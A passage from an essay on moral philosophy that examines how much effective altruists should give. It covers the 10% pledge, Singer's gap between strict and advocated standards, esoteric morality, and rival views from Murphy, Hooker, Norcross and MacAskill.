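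MacAskill prefers to define effective altruism as a project people may take up rather than an obligation. If he is right, asking for a modest share makes sense, and the invitation can appeal to people with very different moral views. In a 2017 survey, however, 56% of members regarded effective altruism more as a duty than as an opportunity. Berg adds that effective altruists don't treat other donors as people who just have different hobbies. Singer, for example, has criticised the entertainment magnate David Geffen's huge gift to Lincoln Center, a performing arts venue in New York, but nobody would criticise Geffen for not taking up pottery. The project view also doesn't explain why the pledge asks for 10%. People can put as much or as little as they like into a project such as pottery, so a mere project could take 1% of a person's income, or 75%.

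MacAskill also concentrates on effectiveness because philosophers have paid far more attention to how much people should give than to how to do the most good. Berg accepts that the research matters, but it helps nobody until someone acts on it. Nearly everyone who hears of effective altruism could donate, but very few could run a clinical trial, so a movement that cared mainly about research would leave most of its members with little to do.

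Of the candidates, a conditional obligation comes closest to working. The philosopher Theron Pummer defends this kind of obligation with an example in which one runaway trolley is heading towards a stranger and another towards a hundred strangers. You can stop only one trolley, and you will lose an arm whichever one you stop. Pummer thinks you may refuse to lose the arm, but if you are willing to lose it, you must save the hundred. Similarly, people might be free to decide whether to make a costly gift, but obliged to use it well if they do.

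Berg agrees that this could justify the asymmetry but objects that few people would be comfortable with the view. Many who reject consequentialism see no general duty to make one's help as effective as possible, and consequentialists won't accept that people may refuse to help merely because it requires a sacrifice. The view would therefore be a poor way to unite a movement, though this doesn't show that it is false. A more damaging objection, which she takes from the philosopher Brian Berkey, is that Pummer's view seems to let people choose a much less effective charity if they care more about its work. To rule that out, he can say that it is wrong to do much less good when doing more would require only a slightly greater sacrifice. But then people sometimes have to help even if they hadn't already decided to, so the obligation is no longer merely conditional.

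Finally, giving away 20% or 50% might alienate people from their own lives. Berg points out that parents spend far more than a tenth of their income on their children without feeling this way. A mother whose child survived cancer might happily give 20% to cancer research but feel detached from a 10% gift towards treating parasitic worms. Strict rules about where to give may therefore alienate people more than strict rules about how much to give.

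Berg concludes that effective altruists should probably ask for more. The alternative, relaxing their standard of effectiveness, would mean giving up the idea that defines the movement.

### What a shared number is for

Berg allows that another explanation might justify the asymmetry. The best one is that a movement benefits from having the same number for everyone, even if a different number would have done just as well. Hutchinson wanted one pledge for this reason in 2014. She thought the way to persuade others was for many people to stand together behind the same commitment. A common figure also helps members keep their giving up, because people who work out their own share each year can always find reasons to make it smaller.

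Effective altruists often call 10% a Schelling point, a game theory term for the option people choose when they need to match each other but can't communicate. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York might both go to Grand Central Station. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Functions of a community standard in the 2%/8% fuzzies/utilons debate*, DirectedEvolution (2023) objects that donors can talk to each other and don't need to match, since a gift of 8% buys just as many mosquito nets if everyone else gives 12%. That is correct, and it means the technical term doesn't apply, but a shared number can still make a promise easier to explain and to copy.

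If so, the asymmetry is less embarrassing than it looks. Effective altruists choose charities by their results, and they could choose the percentage they publicly ask for in the same way. Asking for 10% would then be as strict as recommending GiveWell's top charities, provided that it does more good than asking for 5% or 20%. Berg is right that effective altruists haven't shown this. The reply also concerns only what a movement should ask for. As mhendric, a commenter on DirectedEvolution's post, put it, the practical reasons for choosing ten don't explain why anyone's duty to the global poor would end there.

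### The 2%/8% proposal

Some people would give a tenth of their income to charity but don't want all of it to go where effective altruists recommend. Pummer suggests that someone with a personal connection to a cause may sometimes support a charity that is half as effective, as long as they give twice as much. Berg calls this "big altruism" and points out that it quickly becomes impossible. If an arts charity does a tenth as much good per dollar, a donor would have to give their entire income to match an ordinary 10% pledge.

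DirectedEvolution's alternative is much easier to meet. Donors would promise 2% of their income to any charity they like, and another 8% to charities that careful analysis has found to be highly effective. The "fuzzies" in the post's title are the warm feelings that come from a gift, and the "utilons" are the good it does. In a stricter version, the second part is 10%, which makes 12% in total. Nobody would have to support a less effective charity, so existing members could carry on as before, but effective altruists would introduce the idea to outsiders differently.

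DirectedEvolution thinks that outsiders hear the current pledge as a demand that *all* their donations go to approved causes. The journalist Nicholas Kristof got roughly that impression from a conversation with one effective altruist. A pledge that openly allowed donations to a school or an opera house might attract people who want to support those as well as effective charities. Two donors who each give $8,000 to fight malaria and $2,000 to the opera do more against malaria than one donor who gives $10,000 to fight it. If everyone earned the same and gave the full 2% to other causes, the split pledge would need 25% more members than the present one to raise as much for effective charities. DirectedEvolution doesn't claim to know whether it would attract that many, and asks for evidence on how people respond.

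mhendric doubted that it would. The present pledge already leaves people with 90% of their income, some of which they can give to the opera. He also thought that DirectedEvolution had misread the critics. They don't accept that malaria charities do the most good and then ask for permission to give elsewhere. They think that effective altruists have ranked the charities wrongly, and an official allowance for second-rate causes would not win them over. It might even look like a trick to get more people to sign.

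Another commenter, Jason, raised what seems to be the decisive objection. Under the new standard, someone who gives 8% to effective charities would keep the pledge if they also gave 2% to the opera, but not if they gave only the 8%. A donation to entertain mostly wealthy audiences would then determine whether they kept the pledge. Jason also thought that the split would add a second arbitrary number to the first. Even people who aren't religious have heard of giving a tenth, but a split of eight and two is unfamiliar, and seven and three would do just as well. He suggested instead telling people that many members support other causes on top of their pledge.

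In reply, DirectedEvolution suggested replacing the fixed percentage with a share that rises with income. The rough figures were nothing for people earning less than $10,000 to $20,000, 10% at $80,000 and 90% at $10 million. Singer's Giving Scale also rises with income, but much less steeply.

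## Can someone hold a strict standard and advocate a looser one?

Singer has never withdrawn his 1972 argument, and he repeats it in the book that recommends giving 5%. He concedes that the argument requires most people to give much more than that. He therefore publicly recommends far less than he thinks most readers ought to give, and some critics find this condescending or dishonest.

### Acting and advocating

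Singer defends the gap in his final chapter. His argument has seven steps:

1. "What ought I to do?" and "What moral code should I promote?" are separate questions. Promoting a code is itself an act, and whether to do it depends on its effects.
2. A code helps people only if others follow it, so it has to suit human nature. Human beings care much less about distant strangers than about people they know.
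3. If Singer urged everyone who is financially comfortable to give until they were nearly poor, few would do it, and not many people would get help.
4. He should therefore advocate the level that will raise the most money, which he takes to be roughly 5% for the comfortable.
5. Praise and blame also influence what people do. In public, at least, they should follow the same standard, so people who do much better than most deserve praise, and people who do much worse deserve blame.
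6. Someone deciding how much to give can't use human nature as an excuse. It may explain why a person gives too little, but that person is free to give more.
7. So a person can consistently advocate 5% and have a duty to give far more.

Paul Farmer, the American doctor who co-founded the medical charity Partners in Health, lived roughly this way. He took no holidays and bought no luxuries. But he encouraged his staff to take holidays, and he didn't criticise people who spent money on themselves as long as they gave something to the poor. His co-founder Jim Kim thought nobody else should or could be just like Farmer, and that the poor would never get decent health care if they had to wait for many more people like him.

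Singer applies the rule about praise and blame to Bill and Melinda Gates. By 2019 they had given away $50 billion, and their foundation declared on its website that all lives have equal value. They also had a house worth an estimated $127 million and a Leonardo manuscript that Bill Gates had bought for $30.8 million. By the strict principle, they were doing less than they should. Singer praises them anyway, because they had given far more than most very rich people and had set an example for other billionaires. He separates the question of whether someone acts wrongly from the question of whether to blame them, which depends on what the blame would achieve.

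The sixth step is too simple, at least for a consequentialist. Someone who gives half their income but quits after two years donates one year's income in total, while someone who gives a tenth for forty years donates four. A donor with good evidence that they would burn out at 50% should plan around that, just as Singer plans around the psychology of his readers. This narrows the gap between the two questions but doesn't close it, because few people who give 5% have any evidence that giving 8% would make them quit.

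### Sidgwick and esoteric morality

Singer's distinction goes back to Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian who wrote *The Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick considered what a utilitarian should do when a common moral rule has justified exceptions but announcing them would weaken the rule. His answer, reprinted in Pomona College's teaching handout *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, was that it may be right to do and privately recommend something that it would be wrong to advocate openly. He thought it may also be right to teach one group of people something that it would be wrong to teach another, and that with perfect secrecy it might even be right to do something one shouldn't recommend to anybody.

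Philosophers use the term "esoteric morality" for a morality that differs from the one its holders teach in public. Sidgwick knew that most people reject the idea, and he thought their rejection was useful. He concluded in *The Methods of Ethics* that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric".

Singer applied the point to giving in *One World* (2002). People who hear that they do wrong unless they make real sacrifices for strangers may respond by taking less notice of the moral rules they used to follow, rather than by giving more. Singer wrote that if a highly demanding morality has worse effects than a milder one, we ought to advocate the milder one.

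De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defend Sidgwick's whole position. Their hardest case is a surgeon who could kill one patient during a delicate operation, without anyone suspecting, and use the organs to save four others. They accept that the surgeon ought to do it, but only because the example guarantees perfect secrecy, and they add that nobody should recommend such an act. They also suggest that asking people to give something like 10% may get better results than asking for everything they can spare.

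The surgeon's case and the donor's are less alike than their shared label implies. On this view, the surgeon's act is right only if nobody finds out. Giving away half one's income doesn't become wrong when the neighbours hear about it, and a few of them might do the same. At most, the donor has a reason not to tell everyone else that they must give as much. This is the mildest of Sidgwick's claims, and someone can accept it while still thinking that the surgeon's act would be murder.

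### Publicity, Government House and the noble lie

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, took the opposite view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His publicity condition requires people choosing principles of justice for their society to assume that everyone will know those principles and know that everyone else accepts them. The condition is appealing because people who have to live by a principle, and may be criticized under it, can see what it is and argue about it. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and a recommended level of charity is a much smaller matter. But other philosophers, including Brad Hooker and T. M. Scanlon, also tie morality closely to principles that people could openly share.

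*Publicity in morality* (Hooker, 2010) replies directly to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Ordinary act-consequentialism judges every act by its results, including acts of recommending, blaming and punishing, so the right act may be one that nobody should recommend, even in private. Hooker and his opponents agree on this implication but disagree about whether it counts against the theory. Hooker also notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons for being open about ethics in most circumstances.

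Bernard Williams, a philosopher and critic of utilitarianism, called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism". He had in mind colonial officials who teach the local population simple rules but quietly exempt themselves whenever they judge that an exception would do more good. Singer agrees that the officials' attitude is objectionable, but denies that esoteric morality has to involve it.

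Singer's own case supports him up to a point. He keeps the strict rule for himself, and for anyone else who accepts his argument, and offers the public an easier one, whereas the officials keep the freedom for themselves and give the strict rules to everyone else. Williams's complaint still applies in part, because Singer has decided how much morality his readers can take, which is a little patronising, though a good deal of teaching is too.

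The charge of dishonesty is more serious. The economist Bryan Caplan once debated Singer and heard him recommend giving about 10% of income without explaining how this fit with his much higher demand. Caplan's *Singer and the Noble Lie* concludes that Singer was almost certainly pretending to be moderate for the greater good. The phrase "noble lie" comes from Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates proposes teaching citizens that they are born from the earth into gold, silver and bronze classes, a myth that only the rulers would know to be false.

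The podcaster Joe Walker later put the question to Singer in an interview, *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets* (2023). Singer agreed that the 10% figure is an example of esoteric morality, provided that asking for 10% raises more than asking for a larger share. He said he was relying on Walker not to put this at the start of the programme. He also said that anyone who asks why they should stop at 10% will be told honestly that the figure is meant for general use and that they should give more if they are prepared to. Caplan reprinted the exchange as confirmation in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*.

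Singer's stricter standard is hardly a secret. His 1972 essay is one of the most widely taught texts in moral philosophy. *The Life You Can Save* sets out both standards, and its last chapter explains why they differ. Readers who missed the explanation in Caplan's debate could have found it in the 2009 edition.

Whether Singer is lying depends on what he asserts. "Please give 5%" is a request, and asking people for less than you think they owe isn't lying. A charity that asks for £10 a month isn't claiming that its supporters can't afford £20. But Singer would be lying if he said "Anyone who gives 5% has done everything they ought to do", because he thinks that is false, and in places he comes close to saying it. He asks how he can say that people who give 5% are "fulfilling their obligations", and his answer shows only that saying so would be useful. He also tells people on lower incomes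 that reaching 1% will let them feel they have done their share. But he concedes in the same chapter that 5% "falls far short of the moral argument", so an attentive reader won't be misled about his view.

A donor who uses only the online calculator might be misled, because they see a suggested amount but never learn that the calculator's inventor thinks they should give several times as much. Most people tolerate such selective emphasis in fundraising but would mind it more in a philosophy lecture.

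Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a theory esoteric if, supposing it is true, the theory itself gives some people sufficient reason not to embrace it. Embracing a theory means both believing it and relying on it when deciding what to do. Singer clearly wants people to believe his principle, but he would rather that readers who find it daunting rely on the Giving Scale. His view is therefore esoteric about what some people should use to decide how much to give, though it is open about what is true.

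### Readers who know both standards

Publishing the strict standard answers most of the honesty objection, but it creates a practical problem. Sidgwick wanted secrecy because he feared that a rule would lose its force once people learned it was only a useful simplification, and anyone who finishes Singer's book knows this about the 5% standard.

Readers who reject the strict argument can consistently give 5%, either because they think it a decent amount or because they hold a theory on which morality requires only a moderate share. But Singer can't tell someone who finds the strict argument convincing that 5% is enough, since by the sixth step of his own argument they have no excuse for stopping there. He can tell them that 5% is a start, and that nobody will criticise them for going no further. He suggests they do significantly more than they have been doing, see how it feels, and then try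 to set a new "personal best".

Many standards remain useful even when people know that doing more would be better. Governments that advise people to eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day don't deny that seven might be better, and people who know this can still find five a helpful target. The comparison is imperfect because someone who stops at five portions bears the loss themselves, whereas the loss from a donor stopping at 5% falls on a stranger who had no say in setting the standard.

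Sebo (2023), in *Esoteric Altruism*, distinguishes indirect reasoning from deceiving others and from deceiving oneself. A footballer who wants to win the World Cup should use that aim to choose tactics, then concentrate on the tactics rather than work out how each pass affects the chance of winning the tournament. Similarly, a donor can keep the aim of helping as much as possible, settle on a percentage they can sustain, and stop reconsidering it every month, without anyone having to believe anything false.

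Deception has drawbacks that indirect reasoning doesn't, including the risk of being exposed and the difficulty of growing while keeping a secret. When Walker asked for a historical example of a noble lie that had worked, Singer couldn't think of one on the spot. Sebo adds that this is a greater worry for effective altruism than for utilitarianism, because a moral theory could be true even if nobody ought to believe it, but a practical project that nobody ought to take up is pointless. He tentatively thinks that effective altruism needs a moderate amount of all three, and that this isn't a serious problem. The giving percentages seem to require only the first.

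A reader might also conclude that Singer doesn't mean the strict standard seriously. The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised this possibility in his 2010 review of the book for *The New York Review of Books*, whose subscribers had a median household income of $123,600. At that income, the 5% standard required giving $6,180, and Nagel guessed that the strict standard would require subscribers to give more than half of their income. He told his readers that they were not going to give away half, and that Singer knew this. Singer admits that he gives less than he thinks he should. About ten years before the review, a profile in *The New Yorker* put his giving at 20% of his income.

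Nagel explains this by saying that Singer's "ought" is weaker than it sounds. In some of his writings, Singer holds that reasons for action depend on what a person wants. The strict principle then describes what morality requires, but someone who also cares about other things can ignore it without being irrational. On that reading, a donor can accept both standards by holding that giving 5% is morally wrong but still reasonable.

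Nagel thinks Singer is wrong here. People have become vegetarians or major donors because Singer's arguments convinced them they were being inconsistent, which suggests that reasoning can change what people want. If so, a reader who knows the strict standard will feel some pressure from it and find it harder to be satisfied with giving 5%.

Singer doesn't soften every demand to suit his audience. Walker pointed out that *Animal Liberation* (1975) called for a boycott of meat, even though asking people to eat less of it might have achieved more. Singer replied that giving is a continuum, whereas abolishing slavery was a definite demand that would end the evil. He added that he hadn't found it hard to give up meat. His second reply is better, because eating meat is also a matter of degree. Still, people can finish giving up meat, which almost nobody can do with giving money on the strict view.

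### Better and worse, with no line between them

Alastair Norcross, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, thinks that searching for the correct line is a mistake. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (2006), he argues that "we should reject the notion that morality issues demands at all". On this view, which philosophers call scalar consequentialism, acts are better or worse than the alternatives, by larger or smaller amounts, and there is no further fact about which of them are right.

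Percentages make it easy to see the case against a sharp line between wrong and right. For someone earning $60,000, each extra 1% is $600, which buys about a hundred mosquito nets at GiveWell's price. Going from 9% to 10% protects as many people as going from 10% to 11%. If 10% were the line, the first increase would be a duty and the second would be optional, even though both do the same amount of good.

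*Degrees and Demands* (2025), a discussion of Norcross's later work, agrees that any such cut-off is arbitrary. Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, disagrees. He sees nothing wrong with deriving an absolute like "right" from a property that comes in degrees, and denies that Norcross has shown every threshold to be arbitrary. Height, for example, comes in degrees, but a person either can or can't reach the top shelf. This is a fair point about thresholds in general, but it does little to support 5% or 10%. The obvious candidate for a natural threshold in giving is Singer's strict standard, the point where a further gift would do as much harm as good.

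Scalar consequentialists can still use a percentage. Norcross (2020), in *Morality by degrees*, allows that many people find it easier to follow simple commands than to weigh reasons of varying strength, so talk of right and wrong may have practical benefits. He also thinks that such claims can be true relative to a context. "She gave enough" might be true among people who have all promised a tenth, and false in a religious order whose members own nothing. If he is right, the honesty problem largely disappears, because there is no true requirement for someone who advocates 5% to conceal. One of Caplan's readers defended Singer similarly, saying that a utilitarian attaches no special importance to crossing the line into duty.

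In the popular essay *There is no good and evil, only better and worse*, Norcross offers people who find Singer's demands overwhelming the view that every small step towards something better counts. The philosopher Spencer Case doubts that this kinder message is any less demanding.

*Rethinking Demandingness* (Case 2016) starts from a law that is still on the books but that nobody enforces or takes seriously. However burdensome its wording, the law isn't demanding in any way that should worry people. Case argues that a morality is demanding if it gives people most reason to do burdensome things. Norcross himself says that the badness of murder is as strong a reason against it as its wrongness would be. If so, removing the word "wrong" leaves all the reasons in place, and the badness of letting people die is as strong a reason to give as it was before.

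Case considers the reply that wrong acts deserve guilt and blame, while acts that are merely worse than the alternatives don't. He answers that a consequentialist needn't think anyone *deserves* blame, since blame may be only a tool, as it is in Singer's account of the Gateses. So a scalar consequentialist can say that a donor who gives 10% isn't a wrongdoer, but has no grounds for saying that the donor's next $600 matters less than the last.

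### Having done enough

Some people need to hear that they don't have to keep doing more. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote *Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable* (2014) for readers who felt guilty about not doing enough activism. He argued that different ways of doing good can be compared, so people who dislike protests can do as much good or more by donating. But someone who gives a lot can still feel bad about not giving everything. Alexander replied that no one can stop people from hating themselves for this, but that he preferred to call it "not being perfect".

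Alexander advises anyone who will feel guilty until they have given a certain amount to make that amount 10%. He argues that if the definition of a good person is so strict that nobody meets it, people will feel miserable and do nothing, whereas many will give a tenth if that counts as fulfilling their duty. He therefore recommends defining the duty in whatever way gets the most done, and effective altruists had already settled on 10%. This is Singer's criterion for a public standard, but Alexander applies it to the meaning of "good person" and tells his readers that he is doing so.

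A giving standard can relieve guilt even when people know it was invented. The forty-hour week was also invented, and most people who work it don't feel that they have wronged their employer by stopping there. But employers have agreed to those hours, while the people whom donations would help never agreed to 10%, so those who accept the strict argument may still feel some unease.

Guilt without a definite request can last for decades and achieve very little. Charlie Bresler, who ran The Life You Can Save when the 2019 edition of Singer's book appeared, recalls in the afterword that he went out for a late-night snack as a student and wondered how he could justify eating in a restaurant when the money could help others. He had hundreds of similar thoughts over the next 35 years and did almost nothing about them. His family once put a jar in the kitchen for the money they would save by eating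 at home, but it stayed empty until they removed it. Bresler finally acted after reading Singer's book. He credits the argument and the timing and doesn't mention the 5% figure, so his story leaves open whether a number would have helped sooner.

### When careers matter more than donations

Giving a set percentage can count as doing enough only if money is the main thing people have to offer. Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, argued in *Increasing Demandingness in EA* (2022) that money no longer was the main thing in effective altruism. The movement used to tell people that giving 10% meant they were doing their part. By 2022 it had much more money but was short of people to do the work, so it increasingly urged people to build their careers around important problems.

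Kaufman measured the change with a thought experiment. Suppose you could persuade one person in a group of 10% donors to take up a career that 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, considers a priority. Some of the others would get discouraged and stop donating as a result. How many donors would it be worth losing?

| Year | Donors worth losing | Kaufman's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 3 | Money was scarce and the movement was just starting |
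| 2015 | About 30 | Dedicated donors could give about 60% instead of 10% (a factor of 6), and direct work was worth about 5 times more again |
| 2022 | About 300 | A pledge was worth about $10,000 a year, and a priority career about $3 million |

If a career does 300 times as much good as a pledge, it is hard to keep telling pledgers that they have done their part. The strict argument now applies to how people spend their working lives instead of their money. Kaufman noted that the burden had not grown for everyone, since people who already planned to work for effective altruist organisations now had better pay, less trouble raising funds and less pressure to live frugally.

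Kaufman says the figure of 300 is a guess, and he asked for better estimates. It also reflects conditions in April 2022, when the movement seemed to have more money than it could easily spend. Seven months later, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX removed one of its largest sources of funds. And the ratio applies only to people who could get such a job. For a donor with a one in a hundred chance of succeeding, trying would have about three times the expected benefit of the pledge, which is much easier to reconcile with the idea that giving a tenth is enough.

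Even a ratio of three is awkward, though, because whether people feel they have done enough depends partly on how others treat them. Singer's public standard includes praise and blame. If effective altruists admire only those who change careers, people who give 10% will notice, whatever their official standing under the pledge. Kaufman wanted to encourage those who would thrive in such careers without losing those for whom the sacrifice would be too great, but he wrote that he didn't see how to do it.

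## Could a moderate share be all that morality requires?

Singer treats 5% as a useful figure to advocate, not as the truth about what people owe. Other philosophers think that morality itself asks for a moderate amount, so someone who gives it has no reason to feel guilty. Davis (2024), in *The Strength and Scope of Duty*, separates demanding, moderate and minimalist views of what we owe distant strangers. Davis defends a minimalist view, on which people have no duty to give aid unless they have voluntarily taken one on. (Someone who has signed the 10% Pledge presumably has.)

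Moderate views can be criticized as either too lenient or too demanding. They depend on a category of acts that are good but go beyond duty, which philosophers call supererogatory, and Sidgwick found that category paradoxical. His reasoning implies that if giving 50% is the best thing you can do, you have been "morally lazy" by giving only 10%, as the New Statesman (2022) puts it. Yet according to Ord, most people would regard any donation to an effective charity as admirable but optional. So anyone who thinks giving 10% is our whole duty has to explain both why we must give that much and why we needn't give more.

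### Doing your share

In 1972 Singer considered the argument that if £5 from everyone would be enough, nobody owes more than £5. He rejected it because not everyone gives. The legal and political philosopher Liam Murphy thinks that other people's failure to give shouldn't increase what you owe. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) dismisses the ordinary complaint that morality is too demanding as little more than a defence of the status quo. He objects instead that utilitarianism makes people who do their part take on the work of people who don't. He therefore proposes that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did what they should.

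Suppose ten people each owe $1,000 towards a clinic and five of them refuse to pay. A utilitarian might ask the other five for $2,000 each, but Murphy would still ask them for $1,000 each, even if the clinic then closed.

In *The Life You Can Save*, Singer replies with a version of his pond example in which ten children are drowning and ten adults, including you, are close enough to help. You rescue one child and expect the other adults to rescue the rest, but only four of them do. The other five walk away, leaving five children in the water. Singer thinks you obviously have to go back in, even though you have done your share.

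Keith Horton's *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011) describes a case in which Jane and John come across two drowning children and John refuses to help. Murphy's principle implies that once Jane has saved one child, she may let the other drown, and Murphy accepts this. That is very hard to believe, especially since her clothes are already wet and saving the second child would require little more of her.

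Even with this limit, morality can also demand too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that the limit doesn't reduce what is required of someone who is the only person able to help. If two people are drowning and only you can save them, but you would die doing it, your share is the whole rescue, so the limit doesn't excuse you.

Horton suggests a better argument from fairness. He thinks it is unfair to ask people to do more than their share, whereas Murphy thinks it isn't unfair in the usual sense, because everyone faces the same demand. Horton compares it to a prison warden who promises Jake extra rations for a month of extra work, then demands a second month. The warden couldn't defend this by saying that he treats every prisoner the same way. But unfairness can be slight or serious. Asking Jane to wade back in is slightly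 unfair, and the child's life easily outweighs that. Asking her to give up half her income because millions of others give nothing is much more unfair, and at some point the unfairness might be a good enough reason to refuse.

This is more plausible than an absolute limit, but it doesn't specify what percentage Jane should give. The percentage under Murphy's principle depends on what people are supposed to be sharing, so the principle is less precise than it looks. If the task is to end extreme poverty, Singer's figure of $130 a year from each affluent person would be about right, which is 0.2% of a $60,000 income. But Murphy works out the shares by imagining a world in which everyone does as much good as possible. People in that world would keep giving after extreme poverty ended, until another dollar did as much good for the donor as for the recipient. If we ignore the effects on people's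 willingness to work, that would happen only when incomes were roughly equal, and someone on $60,000 would lose well over half. Because the principle might require 0.2% or more than 50%, it gives little support to a standard of 5% or 10%.

### A rule that everyone could learn

Brad Hooker starts from two common beliefs. Most people think morality requires us to help those in desperate need, Hooker (1998), in *Rule-Consequentialism and Obligations Toward the Needy*, observes, but they don't think it requires enormous sacrifices for strangers. His theory, rule-consequentialism, judges acts by rules, and judges the rules by their results. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, quotes the full definition. Applied to giving, it works roughly like this:

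1. List the possible moral codes, including ones that ask for 1%, 10% or 50% of income.
2. For each code, imagine that the overwhelming majority of every new generation, everywhere in the world, grows up accepting it. Hooker uses 90%.
3. Estimate how much well-being would result, giving some priority to the worst off, and subtract the cost of teaching the code.
4. Choose the code with the best expected result. An act is wrong if that code forbids it.

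The required share is likely to be moderate, partly because so many people share the work. If nearly everyone who can afford to give does so, nobody needs to give very much. Another reason is that raising children to treat strangers' interests as equal to their own would take a great deal of effort, since children naturally care most about themselves and the people close to them. That effort would have to start again with each generation.

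Hooker's method resembles the way Singer chooses a public standard, but Singer asks what request would work best on actual people. Singer also thinks that someone who only meets the standard may still be acting wrongly, whereas on Hooker's theory, people who follow the best code have done everything morality requires.

The theory also blocks the repetition that makes Singer's argument so demanding, where each donation is followed by a duty to make another. Hooker's rule, which *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness* (Sauchelli, 2025) quotes in full, is based on a donor's total sacrifice so far, not on each gift separately. Under this rule, people should help those in greater need even if their total sacrifice becomes significant, but they may stop once it is high enough.

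Hooker's limit seems to imply that someone who has reached it after forty years of generous giving may walk past a drowning child. He accepts that such a limit can look mean, but thinks the duty to help would be intolerably demanding without one. Woollard thinks rule-consequentialists can avoid this implication by treating different kinds of life-saving differently, provided they can justify the distinctions.

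An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports her. You are on your way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives when you see a child drowning. If rescuing a child and donating to charity fell under one general duty to do good, you ought to leave the child and save the two. Many people think you should stop for the child, which suggests that rescuing someone in front of you is a separate and stronger duty. If so, a code could limit how much people must donate without limiting their duty to rescue people in front of them. Singer's argument would also be weaker, because the duty to save the child in the pond would no longer show how much people owe to charity.

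Hooker's theory does not easily yield a percentage, because the best code depends on how faithfully people would follow each rule. In the encyclopedia's example, a strict rule that people obey 30% of the time might do more good than an easier one they obey 80% of the time. If the strict rule required people to give 20% of their income and the easier one 5%, they would give an average of 6% under the strict rule and 4% under the easier one. But if people obeyed the strict rule only 15% of the time, they would give an average of 3%. Nobody has measured how well people would follow a rule that 90% of the world had grown up with.

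The difficulty of teaching a moral code is just as uncertain. Sauchelli doubts that demanding codes are particularly hard to teach. Buddhist novices learn that there is no lasting self, which may encourage them to treat their own interests as less special. Societies have also taught people to accept human sacrifice and suicide attacks, and it isn't clear that this took much effort beyond starting early. These examples show that people can learn to act against their own interests, though a single terrible act is different from giving away a fifth of one's salary every year. If generosity is easier to teach than Hooker assumes, the best code will require more giving.

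Far fewer than 90% of people now follow any such code. Hooker therefore includes a rule about preventing disasters, which can require more help when others don't do their part. He limits that rule too, but under it people today could have a duty to give more than would be enough in a world of generous people.

Woollard also doubts that the best code would contain exact cut-offs, since learners would have to see a large moral difference between nearly identical cases. Her example is about how many people must be in danger before one may break a moral rule, but the same worry applies to the difference between giving 9.9% and 10%. A round number is easy to teach, though, and parents have taught their children to tithe for centuries without explaining the exact cut-off.

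### Giving your own life extra weight

Another view is that people may count their own interests for more than a stranger's. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends a version of this view, arguing that people naturally see the world from their own point of view as well as an impartial one. The encyclopedia uses the example of a multiplier of ten, which would let you keep something worth one unit of well-being to you unless giving it up would produce more than ten units for others.

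A rough calculation suggests that someone who counts their own interests ten times as heavily as a stranger's would still have to give far more than 10%. Economists often find that each doubling of income raises well-being by about the same amount. On that pattern, a dollar is worth sixty times as much to someone living on $1,000 a year as to someone living on $60,000. A donor earning $60,000 with a multiplier of ten would have to keep giving until a dollar was worth only ten times as much to the recipient. They would then have $10,000 left, having given away 83% of their income. To justify stopping at 10%, with $54,000 left, they would have to count their own interests 54 times as heavily as a stranger's.

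The calculation assumes that donations only add to the recipients' income. If the best charities do more good than cash, the multiplier would have to be even higher. People may well be entitled to favour themselves by a factor of 54, but that is much harder to defend than a modest preference for one's own life.

### The very weak principle of sacrifice

In *Giving isn't demanding* (2018), William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Toby Ord take a simpler approach, looking for a duty so easy to meet that the demandingness objection doesn't apply. Under their "very weak principle of sacrifice", most middle-class people in affluent countries ought to use at least 10% of their income to improve other people's lives effectively.

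"Middle-class" here means the top half of earners in a rich country. The principle makes an exception for people with unusually high living costs, such as those with a disability that requires expensive care. It applies to most of the rest, though the authors don't say exactly who else is excluded. They estimate that if just half of Americans followed it, donations would rise by $612 billion a year.

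Their case rests on how little a tenth of income adds to the happiness of people who are already well off. They compare Americans at different income levels and conclude that losing 10% of one's income lowers happiness by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. Giving may also make donors happier, which would offset some of the loss. Someone who gives $5,500 of a $55,000 income each year would save about one life a year, on GiveWell's estimate for mosquito nets, and lose about a tenth of a point of happiness.

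They add that whether a duty is too demanding depends on the stakes as well as the sacrifice, so a duty can require a great sacrifice without being too demanding if enough is at stake. Most people already accept this in some form. They would have little sympathy for a soldier who refused to miss dinner to save a village, but they would sympathize with one who refused to die to save the village's post office.

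Both arguments also support giving much more than a tenth. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness, and losing a tenth lowers happiness by 0.1 points, then losing half would lower it by about 0.66. That loss is real, but small compared with the five lives a year that half of $55,000 could save. MacAskill (2011), in a blog post also titled *Giving isn't demanding*, used similar evidence to argue that even giving 50% isn't too demanding. He pointed out that someone who earned £40,000 and gave away half would still be among the richest 2% of people in the world.

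The words "at least" in the very weak principle leave open whether morality requires more than 10%. But the principle does show that people who reject Singer's conclusion as too demanding need another reason for giving less than 10%, and it is hard to think of a good one for most comfortable people.

### Is a tenth really easy for everyone?

Eamon Aloyo of Leiden University supports the search for a very weak principle but thinks this one asks too much of some people and too little of others. The earlier examples of what a New York school secretary and a surgeon would give under the Giving Scale come from his article *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*.

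The secretary takes home $40,000 a year, or $3,333 a month, which puts him in the top half of American earners. Childcare for an infant in New York State costs about $1,250 a month. If he also paid the median rent for a one-bedroom flat, he would be $617 over budget before buying any food, so he can't afford the flat even if he gives nothing. If he shares it and pays half the rent, he has about $730 a month left for food, transport, health care and student debt. A tithe of $333 would take nearly half of that, which is more than a very weak sacrifice.

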